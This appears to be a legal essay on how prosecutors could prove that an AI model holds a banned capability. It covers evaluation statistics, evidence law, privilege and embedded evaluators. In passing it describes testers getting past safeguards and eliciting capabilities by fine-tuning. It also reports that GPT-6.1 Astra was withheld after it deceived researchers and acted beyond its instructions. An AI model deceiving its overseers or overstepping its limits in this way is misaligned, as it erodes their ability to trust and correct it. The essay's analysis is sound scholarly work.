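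A court in Munich decided *GEMA v. OpenAI* in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, using simple requests and no web search, and ChatGPT produced large parts of them. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what they asked the model to write. The court held OpenAI responsible, partly because the requests were so simple. It also held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics. The judgment was open to appeal.

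The Munich court's emphasis on simple requests is a good guide when a charge concerns what a company's product does for customers, but elaborate prompting matters less when the charge is possessing a model that contains something forbidden. If a tester types in one sentence of a novel and gets back the next hundred pages, the text was in the model, however many tricks it took to extract. In a hacking case, a prosecutor could similarly compare the ideas the testers supplied with those in the finished attack.

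### What legislators could write

A statute could settle much of this in advance, for example by requiring jurors to judge the system as the company supplies it, with its safeguards on. Jurors would still have to decide whether "as supplied" includes what happens when a customer gets around the safeguards. If it does, AISI's record of getting past every system's safeguards would be powerful evidence for the prosecutor. If it doesn't, a weak filter would protect the company almost as well as a strong one.

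The American superintelligence bill covers systems that "can easily be modified", which leaves the jury to decide what counts as easy. Jurors could use the factors from *One TRW*, but the bill doesn't specify whether the modification must be easy for an amateur or for an expert. In their summary of the bill, its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also call for a new federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This suggests that they see a capability as part of the model, and that a company could not comply just by adding a filter, though a court would give the summary little weight.

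The early versions of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, went furthest towards the prosecutor's view. They defined a "hazardous capability" as one that could enable certain harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, in a way that would be significantly more difficult without the model. The definition applied "even if the hazardous capability would not manifest but for fine tuning" and other modifications by outside experts trying to demonstrate it. If a criminal statute used those words, the defence could hardly argue that the testers had built a different product. The jury would mainly have to decide how much more difficult the harm would be without the model, and a comparison like the one Anthropic made with Haiku would be important evidence for the defence.

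Legislators had dropped that definition by the time they passed the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), relied mainly on civil enforcement. It required developers to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, using tests that took safeguards into account "as appropriate". In a criminal trial, both phrases would leave the jury to decide how much elicitation was reasonable.

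Under the final text, anyone who fine-tuned a large model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, had created a new model covered by the Act. Copies with less fine-tuning were meant to count as derivatives of the original. Testers rarely use anywhere near that much computing power, so the original developer would have been responsible for almost any model they produced. But read literally, the definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap fine-tuning that testers and criminals do. A court might instead treat the cost as part of the upper limit, but defendants in a criminal case could ask for the literal reading.

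Legislators could also specify the amount of testing effort in the offence itself, for example 100 hours of work by a person with ordinary programming skills, using public tools and $10,000 of computing. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating ways around safeguards uses similar factors, including how much skilled prompting an attack takes, how many retries it needs, and how easily people can find the technique. If the statute set these limits, the jury would only have to decide whether the testers had stayed within them and whether the model had succeeded. The statute would still need to set a date for the test, because better public scaffolds could let the same model succeed within the same limits a year after its release.

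## How certain can repeated test runs make a jury?

A model may score differently when it takes the same test again, even if both sides accept the testers' prompts, tools and number of attempts. If the prosecutor's expert ran the test only once, a defence lawyer will ask what a second run would have shown. Statisticians can answer only with a range of scores, and neither American nor English law defines how wide that range must be to leave room for reasonable doubt.

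### Why the same test gives different scores

The software that runs a language model normally picks each token at random, favouring those the model gives a higher probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

Repeated runs of the same test often give different answers, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a model's next word could be "know" or "have". In one run "know" was more probable, by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" was, by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers differed from that word on. Servers also process requests from different customers in batches, as *The Token Not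 Taken* (2026) explains, and a different batch can change the order of addition. A tester may therefore get a different answer because more people were using the service at the time.

Yuan and colleagues ran small models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size with random choice switched off. In the worst case, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 9 percentage points. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation.

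Agents' runs have more opportunities to diverge because each step builds on the last. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent, and setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation.

An AI grader adds its own variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one 95-task test, in which the grader wrote new marking criteria for each run. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% and averaged 69.4%. If a statute set the limit at 70%, the verdict could depend on which run the prosecutor had. Averaging all 23 runs would not settle the question either, because the 95% interval for the average, about 67% to 72%, includes the limit.

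Scores can also depend on how instructions are worded, both those for the model, as the Hochlehnert study found, and those for the grader. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a "label-only" set-up for the grader lowered a model's total by about 4 points, although the model's answers stayed the same.

Many tests are much steadier than this. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point between runs, and the least stable tests tended to be small. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measured the two sources of variation separately and found standard deviations of about 1 point for the agents and slightly less for the grader.

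An overall score can stay nearly the same across repeated runs while individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a coding agent in which the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of 32 test points, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. *Behind Aggregate Scores* reports that rerunning an unchanged grader on unchanged answers moved the total by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. These stable totals give some support to a prosecutor who has to prove an overall rate. But if the charge depends on one particular task, a single pass or fail on that task is weak evidence until somebody repeats or checks it.

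### One success in 500 attempts

If a model writes a working attack in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Under a law that bans systems "capable of" writing such attacks, a 1% success rate arguably meets the standard, because an attacker can leave the model running overnight.

That argument works only if the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. Success is obvious when an attack takes over a computer. But a novice with 500 versions of a laboratory procedure would have to try them one by one, and might give up or run out of money before reaching the right one.

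Repeated runs can also lead to a false accusation. If the model can't write the attack at all, but the marking program wrongly passes 1% of failures, then 500 attempts have the same 99.3% chance of yielding at least one false success. An isolated success therefore needs a human check before a jury sees it.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true across a set of tasks. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the tasks on one attempt. The formula predicts that it would solve 88% at least once in five attempts, but it solved only 52.9%, because it could do some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. It solved 15.5% on all five attempts. A prosecutor would quote the 52.9% under a statute about what a model "can" do, while the defence would quote the 15.5% if the model had to do it "reliably".

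Failures are harder to interpret. If a model fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate may be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of 3% would fail all 100 attempts about one time in 20, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 4.8%. When every attempt fails, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter in the manual on scientific evidence for American judges, gives a similar example. Firearms examiners made no errors on 45 pairs of cartridges from different guns, but their true error rate could still have been as high as 6.5%.

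A developer who testifies that the attack failed 100 times has said little about what a criminal who keeps trying could do. About 300 failures in a row would bring the upper limit on the attack's success rate down to 1%. But the defendant does not have to prove that the rate is zero, and if the prosecutor cannot show the jury a successful attack, 100 failures may be enough for the defence.

### Sixty successes in 100 tasks

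Suppose the offence is having a system that completes more than half of hacking tasks of a certain kind. Testers set 100 such tasks and the model completes 60. The standard error, which is the likely size of the random error in the score, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from about 50% to 70%.

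The lower end of the interval is close to the legal limit, and its exact position depends on the method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual formula makes intervals too narrow for small tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which here starts at 50.2%. An older "exact" method, which the paper considers too cautious, starts at 49.7%. Two competent statisticians could therefore disagree about whether the interval includes values at which the model would be lawful.

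The result is much weaker evidence if the 100 tasks are variations on a few problems. A model that can exploit one flaw will probably exploit the same flaw under nine other file names, so those nine successes add little evidence. If each problem has *m* variations, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1, then *n* tasks provide only about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones.

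| What the testers ran | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated tasks | 600 | 57% to 63% |
| 100 unrelated tasks | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 10 problems, 10 variations each, ρ = 0.5 | 60 | 38% to 79% |
| 10 problems, 10 variations each, ρ = 1 | 60 | 31% to 83% |

In the last row, the model solves either every variation of a problem or none, so the testers have in effect run only ten tasks. The standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times the one for unrelated tasks. This case is extreme, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found a similar effect in popular tests of Anthropic's models, where allowing for groups of related questions could more than triple the standard error. Even the standard correction for grouping gives unreliable intervals when the test is small, according to Bowyer and colleagues.

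NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Running the same 100 tasks repeatedly can measure the first as precisely as anyone likes. Estimates of the second need a wider margin of error, because they also depend on which questions the testers happened to choose. A statute about "hacking tasks" would normally concern the second, so the testers would need more tasks as well as more runs.

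### A 95% interval is not a 95% chance of guilt

Kaye and Stern explain that "95% confidence" describes the method that produces an interval. If many testers repeated the whole exercise with new samples of tasks, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The figure does not give the probability that one particular interval contains that rate, though jurors will naturally think it means the expert is 95% sure.

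If a model's true rate were exactly 50%, which would be lawful, it would complete 60 or more out of 100 tasks only 2.8% of the time. An expert who sees 60 successes could easily make a similar mistake and say that there is only a 2.8% chance that the model is lawful. Kaye and Stern call this the transposition fallacy, and they find it in several court opinions.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. The authorities test 1,000 models, of which 980 have a true rate of exactly 50% and 20 are far above the limit. The test flags all 20 unlawful models and 2.8% of the lawful ones, which is about 28. More than half of the flagged models are therefore lawful, even though each lawful model had only a 2.8% chance of being flagged.

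Bayesian statistics can give a probability that the rate exceeds 50%, but it needs a starting assumption. A common one is that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before the test. With 60 successes, this gives a probability of about 98%. The defence could object that the assumption puts the chance that the model is unlawful at one half before anyone has heard any evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

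These figures would cover only random error. If the model had memorized the answers, the interval around its score would be just as narrow.

Judges may get little help in keeping these meanings apart. In *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals*, the lawyer Nathan Schachtman praises Kaye and Stern's chapter of the manual but points out that other parts still define confidence intervals wrongly. A judge who looked up the term in the epidemiology chapter's glossary would find one of the wrong definitions.

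### The best of 20 tests

When testers try many prompts and scaffolds, the best score is partly luck. Suppose again that the true rate is 50%, and that testers try 20 scaffolds that make no real difference, each on a fresh set of 100 tasks. The chance that at least one scaffold scores 60 or more is 1 − 0.972²⁰, or about 44%. If the jury hears only about that scaffold, it will think a score that high had only a 2.8% chance of arising by luck.

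Kaye and Stern note that ten heads in the first ten tosses of a coin are strong evidence of bias, but a run of ten heads somewhere in a few thousand tosses is to be expected. They advise lawyers to ask experts which other analyses they tried and how those came out.

Testers who plan ahead can easily avoid the problem by choosing the best scaffold on one set of tasks and then measuring its score on new tasks. If they have no new tasks left, they can require stronger evidence from each result, for instance by dividing the usual 5% error allowance by 20.

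Selection does much less damage if a single genuine success is enough to prove the charge.

### Can "beyond reasonable doubt" have a number?

An expert who gives the jury a 98% probability raises the question of whether 98% is enough to convict. Courts have mostly refused to say. The federal appeals court in Chicago forbids trial judges even to define reasonable doubt for jurors. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), the Nevada Supreme Court reversed a conviction because the trial judge had put the standard at about seven and a half on a scale of ten. English judges tell jurors that they must be "sure".

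*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reviews surveys that asked American judges to put a percentage on proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Their answers averaged about 90%. In one early survey, roughly a third of the judges said 100%, a third said 90 or 95%, and a third said 80%. Jurors in related research averaged 79%. If these answers reflect how judges and jurors decide cases, the same evidence could convict a developer in one courtroom and not in another.

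An appeals court relied on that early survey in *In re As.H.* (2004), a robbery case from Washington, DC. The only evidence against a boy was the victim's identification, and she rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The court held that this was not enough because few judges, if any, would accept 80%. The dissenting judge called it "a search for fool's gold" to try to quantify the standard.

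*Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* argues that courts should tell juries, as a percentage, how certain they must be to convict. It derives the percentage from the harm that each kind of mistake does. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, total expected harm is lowest when jurors convict only if they think the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Some experimental evidence supports using a number. In a study that *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes, changing the verbal definition of the standard of proof had no effect on mock jurors' verdicts, but raising a stated percentage led to more acquittals.

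A numerical standard of proof would be hard to apply because jurors can't measure their own certainty and most evidence doesn't come with a probability. It would also draw attention to whichever element of the offence had one. In an AI trial, jurors might compare the expert's 98% with the required 91% and forget that they must also be sure of what the defendant knew. Jurors who were 91% sure of each of three independent elements would be only 75% sure of all three. On balance, the courts' refusal to set a number seems sensible, but it means that no statistician can tell a jury that an interval "meets" the criminal standard.

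### Statistics as the only evidence

Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether a jury should ever convict someone on statistics alone. In a well-known thought experiment, 25 prisoners are in a yard and 24 of them kill a guard. Nobody can tell which prisoner refused. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, yet most people would not convict any of them on that basis, because the same evidence would justify convicting the innocent man.

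Test results from the defendant's own model record what that model did, much as a breath test measures the alcohol in a particular driver's breath. If an expert testified only that 96% of models of a certain size can write viruses, that would be evidence about a group of models, and a judge should be wary of letting a conviction rest on it.

Courts will accept a conviction based mainly on a probability if it is extreme enough. In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), the English Court of Appeal upheld a robbery conviction that depended on DNA from the door handle of the victim's car, with a match probability of one in a billion. Sixty successes in 100 tasks is far weaker statistical evidence. If the model had completed 95 of 100 unrelated tasks, the 95% confidence interval would be about 89% to 98%, and random error would no longer be a serious defence to a charge that requires a success rate above 50%.

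Courts are less willing to accept probabilities that have no foundation. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a Los Angeles prosecutor multiplied invented probabilities for a blonde ponytail, a yellow car and other features of two robbers to get a one in 12 million chance that a random couple would have them all. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because nobody had shown that the features were independent. An expert who counts ten variations of one hacking problem as ten separate tasks similarly treats related results as independent.

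### Twenty bags out of 121

Drug prosecutions offer the closest precedent for proving a quantity from a sample. In *Means v. State*, a Georgia case from 1988, the prosecution had to prove that the defendant possessed more than 28 grams of a mixture containing cocaine. A government chemist tested 20 of 121 bags, chosen at random, and testified that all 121 looked alike. The court held that the state did not have to test every bag, because the jury could reasonably infer what the rest contained. The New Hampshire Supreme Court took the same approach to representative samples in *State v. Tucker* (2003).

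If all 20 tested bags contain cocaine, then at 95% confidence up to 15 of the other 101 could still contain something else. The sample would be good evidence that the cocaine in the seizure exceeded a weight limit set well below the seizure's total weight, but poor evidence that every bag contained cocaine.

The Supreme Court of Illinois was stricter in a 1996 case about five packets of a white rocky substance. The chemist had tested two, which contained cocaine and together weighed 0.59 grams, but the charge required at least one gram. The court refused to let the jury guess what the other three contained, because dealers often sell fakes and the state could easily have tested them all. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which three tests had been enough for 100 tablets, because their identical markings showed that one press had made them all.

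This reasoning works better for a model than for a bag of drugs in one respect, because exact copies of a model are more alike than any two tablets. A prosecutor who tests one copy therefore has good evidence about every other copy running with the same settings and software.

The comparison fails when the prosecutor moves from copies of the model to tasks. The chemist could choose at random among 121 bags, but nobody has a complete collection of possible hacking tasks to draw 100 from. Testers write tasks themselves or take them from public sources, and they tend to choose ones that a program can mark. The usual formulas assume a random sample, so they don't fit tasks chosen this way. Results can also change between runs, because a model may solve a task once and then fail it, whereas a bag of cocaine gives the same result when tested again. Finally, the chemist's test detects what the law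 forbids, while a hacking exercise may only resemble it.

An American prosecutor could still cite the drug cases for the general principle that a jury may draw conclusions from a fair sample. The Illinois decision would be more useful to the defence, especially if the testers could have run another 200 tasks for a few thousand dollars but didn't.

### What a statistician would need to see

The best time to fix these problems is before the first run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks testers to decide in advance what they are measuring and why. It is mainly about tests in which a model answers questions, but most of its advice would suit agents too. For a criminal case, a statistician would want the report to contain at least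 the following:

- A dated plan that states the legal threshold, the tasks, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success.
- A calculation showing that the test was large enough. If the true rate is 60%, testers need about 260 unrelated tasks for a 90% chance of an interval that lies wholly above 50%. With 100 tasks the chance is only a little better than even.
- The result of every run, including abandoned ones, with the model version, temperature, hardware and prompts. If the testers changed the procedure along the way, the report should explain why and how the scores moved.
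- Results for each task, and a list of which tasks are variations on the same problem, so that another expert can recalculate the interval.
- A comparison of the grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample, including how often the grader passed a failure.

The report should give an uncertainty interval, name the method used to calculate it, and state whether it applies only to the tasks tested or to a wider class of tasks.

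If the charge requires proof of only one working attack, the report can be much shorter, as long as it includes a complete log and a specialist has rerun the attack.

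## Can a developer's own tests convict the developer or its executives?

The company that built a model has usually tested it more thoroughly than anyone else, so a prosecutor may find the best evidence in the company's own files. American juries have convicted executives partly on their companies' test results. Stewart Parnell ran the Peanut Corporation of America, which shipped peanut products after laboratory tests had found salmonella and sent customers false certificates. The resulting salmonella outbreak killed nine people in 2008 and 2009, but prosecutors charged Parnell with fraud and with shipping adulterated food, not with the deaths. In 2015 a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

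A score on a hacking exercise needs interpretation, unlike a positive salmonella test, which means much the same to every food scientist. The prosecutor would also have to deal with the rule against hearsay, which protects executives much better than it protects their companies.

### Using a company's documents against the company

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Judges generally exclude it. But under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it against that party. A company's statements include those of anyone it authorised to speak on the subject, and those its employees made about matters within their jobs while they still worked there. A published system card is an authorised statement, and an engineer's private message to a colleague that the model "got into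 the server again" would count as an employee's statement.

The statement need not have looked damaging when it was made. *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents*, an overview for lawyers, explains that rule-makers stopped calling these statements "admissions" in 2011 because a statement can qualify even if it admitted nothing. Prosecutors could therefore use a company's announcement that its model got a record score on a hacking test. Under *Rule 801*, a document cannot by itself establish that its author had the necessary authority or job, but prosecutors can easily prove this in other ways for a system card on the company's website.

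A party's own statements are also largely free of the usual limits on opinions when used against it. The official notes to the original rule favour admitting them even if the speaker had no first-hand knowledge. A prosecutor might therefore try to avoid Rule 702's requirements for expert testimony by reading the jury OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level and calling no expert. The judge could still exclude the label as misleading, and a jury that heard only the label would know very little about what the model had done. Under *Opper v. United States* (1954), federal courts also require independent support for facts that a defendant admitted after the crime, though not for what the defendant said beforehand. A system card published on the day a model is released does not fit clearly into either category. Given these risks, a careful prosecutor would still call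 the testers.

The company can't use Rule 801 to put its own reassurances before the jury, because the rule covers a party's statement only when it is offered against that party. If the prosecutor reads out the alarming page of a report, Rule 106 lets the company have the jury hear any other part that it ought in fairness to consider with that page. Since December 2023, this has applied even if the other part is hearsay. To introduce anything else, the company would need a witness or a hearsay exception.

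A company's records can also help prove what it knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew and treat it as the bank's knowledge. Under that approach, an AI company might be treated as knowing about a capability if one engineer had seen the test result, even if the people who approved the release had not. Other courts have been wary of the idea, and it does not apply to individuals.

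### Using the same documents against an executive

An engineer who writes a test report is normally the company's agent, not the chief executive's. The report is therefore hearsay if a prosecutor offers it against the chief executive to prove what the model can do, unless the executive wrote, adopted or authorised it, or an exception applies. An executive who signs the report adopts it, and one who forwards it with the comment "agreed, this is serious" probably does too, but one who only receives a copy does not.

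Some courts will treat a senior employee as an executive's personal agent. In *Zaken v. Boerer* (1992), a civil case, a woman claimed that her employer had dismissed her for being pregnant. A federal appeals court allowed a vice president's remark as evidence against the head of the company because the vice president answered directly to him. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a head of safety who reports to the chief executive, but would struggle to make it about a tester four levels down.

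The most useful exception covers business records. A judge may admit a record against anyone if a person with knowledge made it at about the time of the events and the company made such records regularly as part of its work. The defendant can still have it excluded by showing that it is untrustworthy. Routine evaluation reports should meet these conditions, but a one-off memo in which a worried employee argues for delaying a release may not. Logs that software generates automatically may not be hearsay, because no person made a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit took that view of a marker that Google Earth placed on a map.

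A prosecutor can avoid the hearsay rule by offering a report only to show what the executive had been told. An email warning that the model could write a working virus is evidence that the executive was warned, even if the warning was wrong. The prosecutor would still need other evidence that the model could write one. If the company and the executive are tried together, the judge might have to tell jurors that they may use the email as evidence of the capability against the company, but only as evidence of the warning against the executive. Jurors would find that difficult, so the executive's lawyers would probably ask for a separate trial.

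English law gives this distinction less weight. Under section 117 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a business document is admissible against any defendant if the information came from someone who could reasonably be supposed to have personal knowledge of it. The judge can exclude the document if its reliability is doubtful.

### "We cannot rule it out"

A company on trial would argue that its danger thresholds are precautionary, and that being unable to rule out a dangerous capability does not prove that the model has it. This argument is sound on the question of capability.

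The same words help the prosecutor prove the defendant's state of mind. If the offence requires only recklessness, the prosecutor can largely prove it by showing that an executive read that a forbidden capability was a serious possibility and released the model anyway. The executive could reply that the risk was justifiable because the company had added safeguards in response to the report. Even if that argument failed, the prosecutor would still need separate evidence that the capability existed.

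In a trial that relied on Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, much could depend on whether the jury saw the public or the private version. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The evaluator METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

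If a statute banned models that double the speed of AI research, neither version would prove the offence, because an estimate of 1.97 is below the limit and calling a breach "plausible" falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The private version would be much better evidence of recklessness, though, because it shows that the company took seriously the possibility that its model was over the limit. A prosecutor might add that the company had given the public the more reassuring account. The defence could correctly answer that the public sentence matched the company's central estimate, but jurors might not be persuaded.

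A company may also object that it designed its tests for internal decisions, not for a court. This objection can affect how much weight the evidence deserves, but it rarely keeps the evidence from the jury. Internal use can even make the evidence stronger, because a company that postpones a valuable product over a test result presumably believes the result. The objection is stronger if the staff ran a quick test to rank two unfinished versions of a model, with no human scores for comparison. Such a test may be good enough to show which version is better but provide little evidence of whether either is dangerous.

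### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

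No law made it a crime to build this model. Under the American superintelligence bill, however, a prosecutor could use the internal records behind OpenAI's decision to cancel the release. The prosecutor would argue that OpenAI itself had found that the model could deceive humans and had thought this serious enough to abandon the launch. Cancelling the release would be no defence, because the bill also covers developing or possessing a system with that ability.

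OpenAI's lawyers would reply that "the bar" was the company's own standard, and that the tests measured how the model tended to behave rather than what it could do. The second argument is weaker than usual, because a model that has deceived someone can plainly do so. But these researchers noticed the model trying to deceive them, which doesn't prove that it could succeed, though they might not know about any attempts that did. The decision not to release the model would help OpenAI a good deal against a charge of recklessly *releasing* a dangerous model, since the company was trying to avoid that risk. It would help much less against a charge of possessing the model, especially if staff kept using it.

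A newspaper's account of what Jain said would itself be hearsay, so the prosecutor would need the company's original statement or a witness who heard it. The test transcripts would be even more useful because they would show whether anyone was deceived.

### Tests that went through the lawyers

A company could ask its lawyers to commission the tests and then claim that the results are privileged. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the attorney-client privilege can protect what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice, but the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. An engineer may be able to keep a memo to the lawyers secret, but cannot use the privilege to avoid testifying that the model broke into the test server.

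Courts are also sceptical of a company's claim that its investigation is confidential when the company would have done the work anyway. After hackers stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers had the security company Mandiant investigate. A federal judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have wanted a similar report even without the lawsuits. A company that tests every model before release would have the same problem. If it has also published the results, it can hardly claim that they are confidential.

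A successful claim of privilege would therefore deprive the prosecutor of a document that is perhaps the clearest evidence of what an executive knew. It would matter less for proving the capability, because somebody else could test the model.

### Compelling companies and individuals to hand over evidence

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves in a criminal case, but the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations don't have this protection. So a grand jury can order an AI company to produce its test reports, chat messages and logs, even if they are incriminating. The order covers records that already exist and normally can't require the company to run a new test.

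Randy Braswell was the president and sole shareholder of two companies. When a grand jury demanded their records, he objected that handing them over would incriminate him personally, because it would show that he had them and knew what they were. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against him because he held the records on the companies' behalf. But prosecutors may not tell the jury that the individual produced the documents, only that the company did. A head of testing who received a similar demand would have to hand over the reports, but could still refuse to answer questions about them if the answers might be incriminating.

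A developer who works alone, without a company, is better protected. The privilege against self-incrimination doesn't cover the contents of documents the developer wrote voluntarily, but it may cover the act of handing them over, if that would reveal that the documents exist and belong to the developer. Prosecutors would usually get a search warrant instead, which doesn't require the developer to do anything. American courts disagree about whether the police can force the owner of encrypted model files to reveal the password.

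California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A corporation could not object that this was self-incrimination. An individual might, but the required-records doctrine could defeat the objection. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the government prosecuted a fruit wholesaler using sales records that wartime price controls had required him to keep, and the Supreme Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination did not cover them. Later cases limited the doctrine to records that are required by an essentially regulatory scheme, are of a kind that people in the business usually keep, and have some public character.

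Those limits matter if the law requires people to report something that is itself a crime. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), prosecutors had charged a man with possessing an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. Registering it would have meant confessing that he had it illegally, so the Supreme Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a full defence. Congress then amended the National Firearms Act to bar prosecutors from using a registration against the person who filed it for earlier or simultaneous offences, and the Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971). If legislators banned certain AI capabilities and also made individual developers report them, the developers would cite *Haynes*. Legislators would probably respond as Congress did, by barring prosecutors from using a report against the person who had to make it.

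English law, by contrast, lets companies claim the privilege against self-incrimination, though statutes often override it. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that the former head of Guinness, the brewing company, had an unfair trial because prosecutors used answers that inspectors had forced him to give. The court distinguished such answers from material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents the police seize under a warrant. An AI company's old test reports would usually count as such material, but a new explanation that a regulator forced an executive to write might not.

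### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators now see some of these records too. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish some safety-relevant information because it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). When METR reviewed the August risk report, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its conclusions depended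 on the missing parts.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which OpenAI pays the computing costs but no fee. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

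Apollo's project with OpenAI has six staff and lasts four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but points out that OpenAI's chief executive had promised access like an employee's.

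These terms govern publication, and a private contract cannot stop a grand jury from demanding the unredacted findings. A court would not need OpenAI's attestation either. If an engineer told an assessor that a model could break out of its test environment, the assessor could repeat this on the witness stand, and it would count as an employee's statement in a case against OpenAI. The committee's copy of Transluce's findings would also be evidence of what committee members had been told.

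An evaluator might try to resist a subpoena, as some academics have. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), a federal appeals court in Boston ruled that two professors did not have to give Microsoft their interviews with employees of its rival Netscape. Prosecutors would rely on the same court's 2012 refusal to protect Boston College's interviews with former Northern Irish paramilitaries from a criminal investigation into a killing.

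An evaluator's written report does not automatically count as the company's own statement, and courts have disagreed about whether a hired expert is the company's agent. *Collins v. Wayne Corp.* (1980) treated an investigator hired by a bus manufacturer after a crash as the manufacturer's agent, while *Kirk v. Raymark Industries* (1995) refused to treat an expert witness as the agent of the company that called him. METR is independent of Anthropic, so it looks more like the expert in *Kirk*. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays for evaluation, is closer to the bus investigator. Either way, the prosecutor could avoid the dispute by calling the evaluator as a witness or by showing that the company had publicly accepted the findings.

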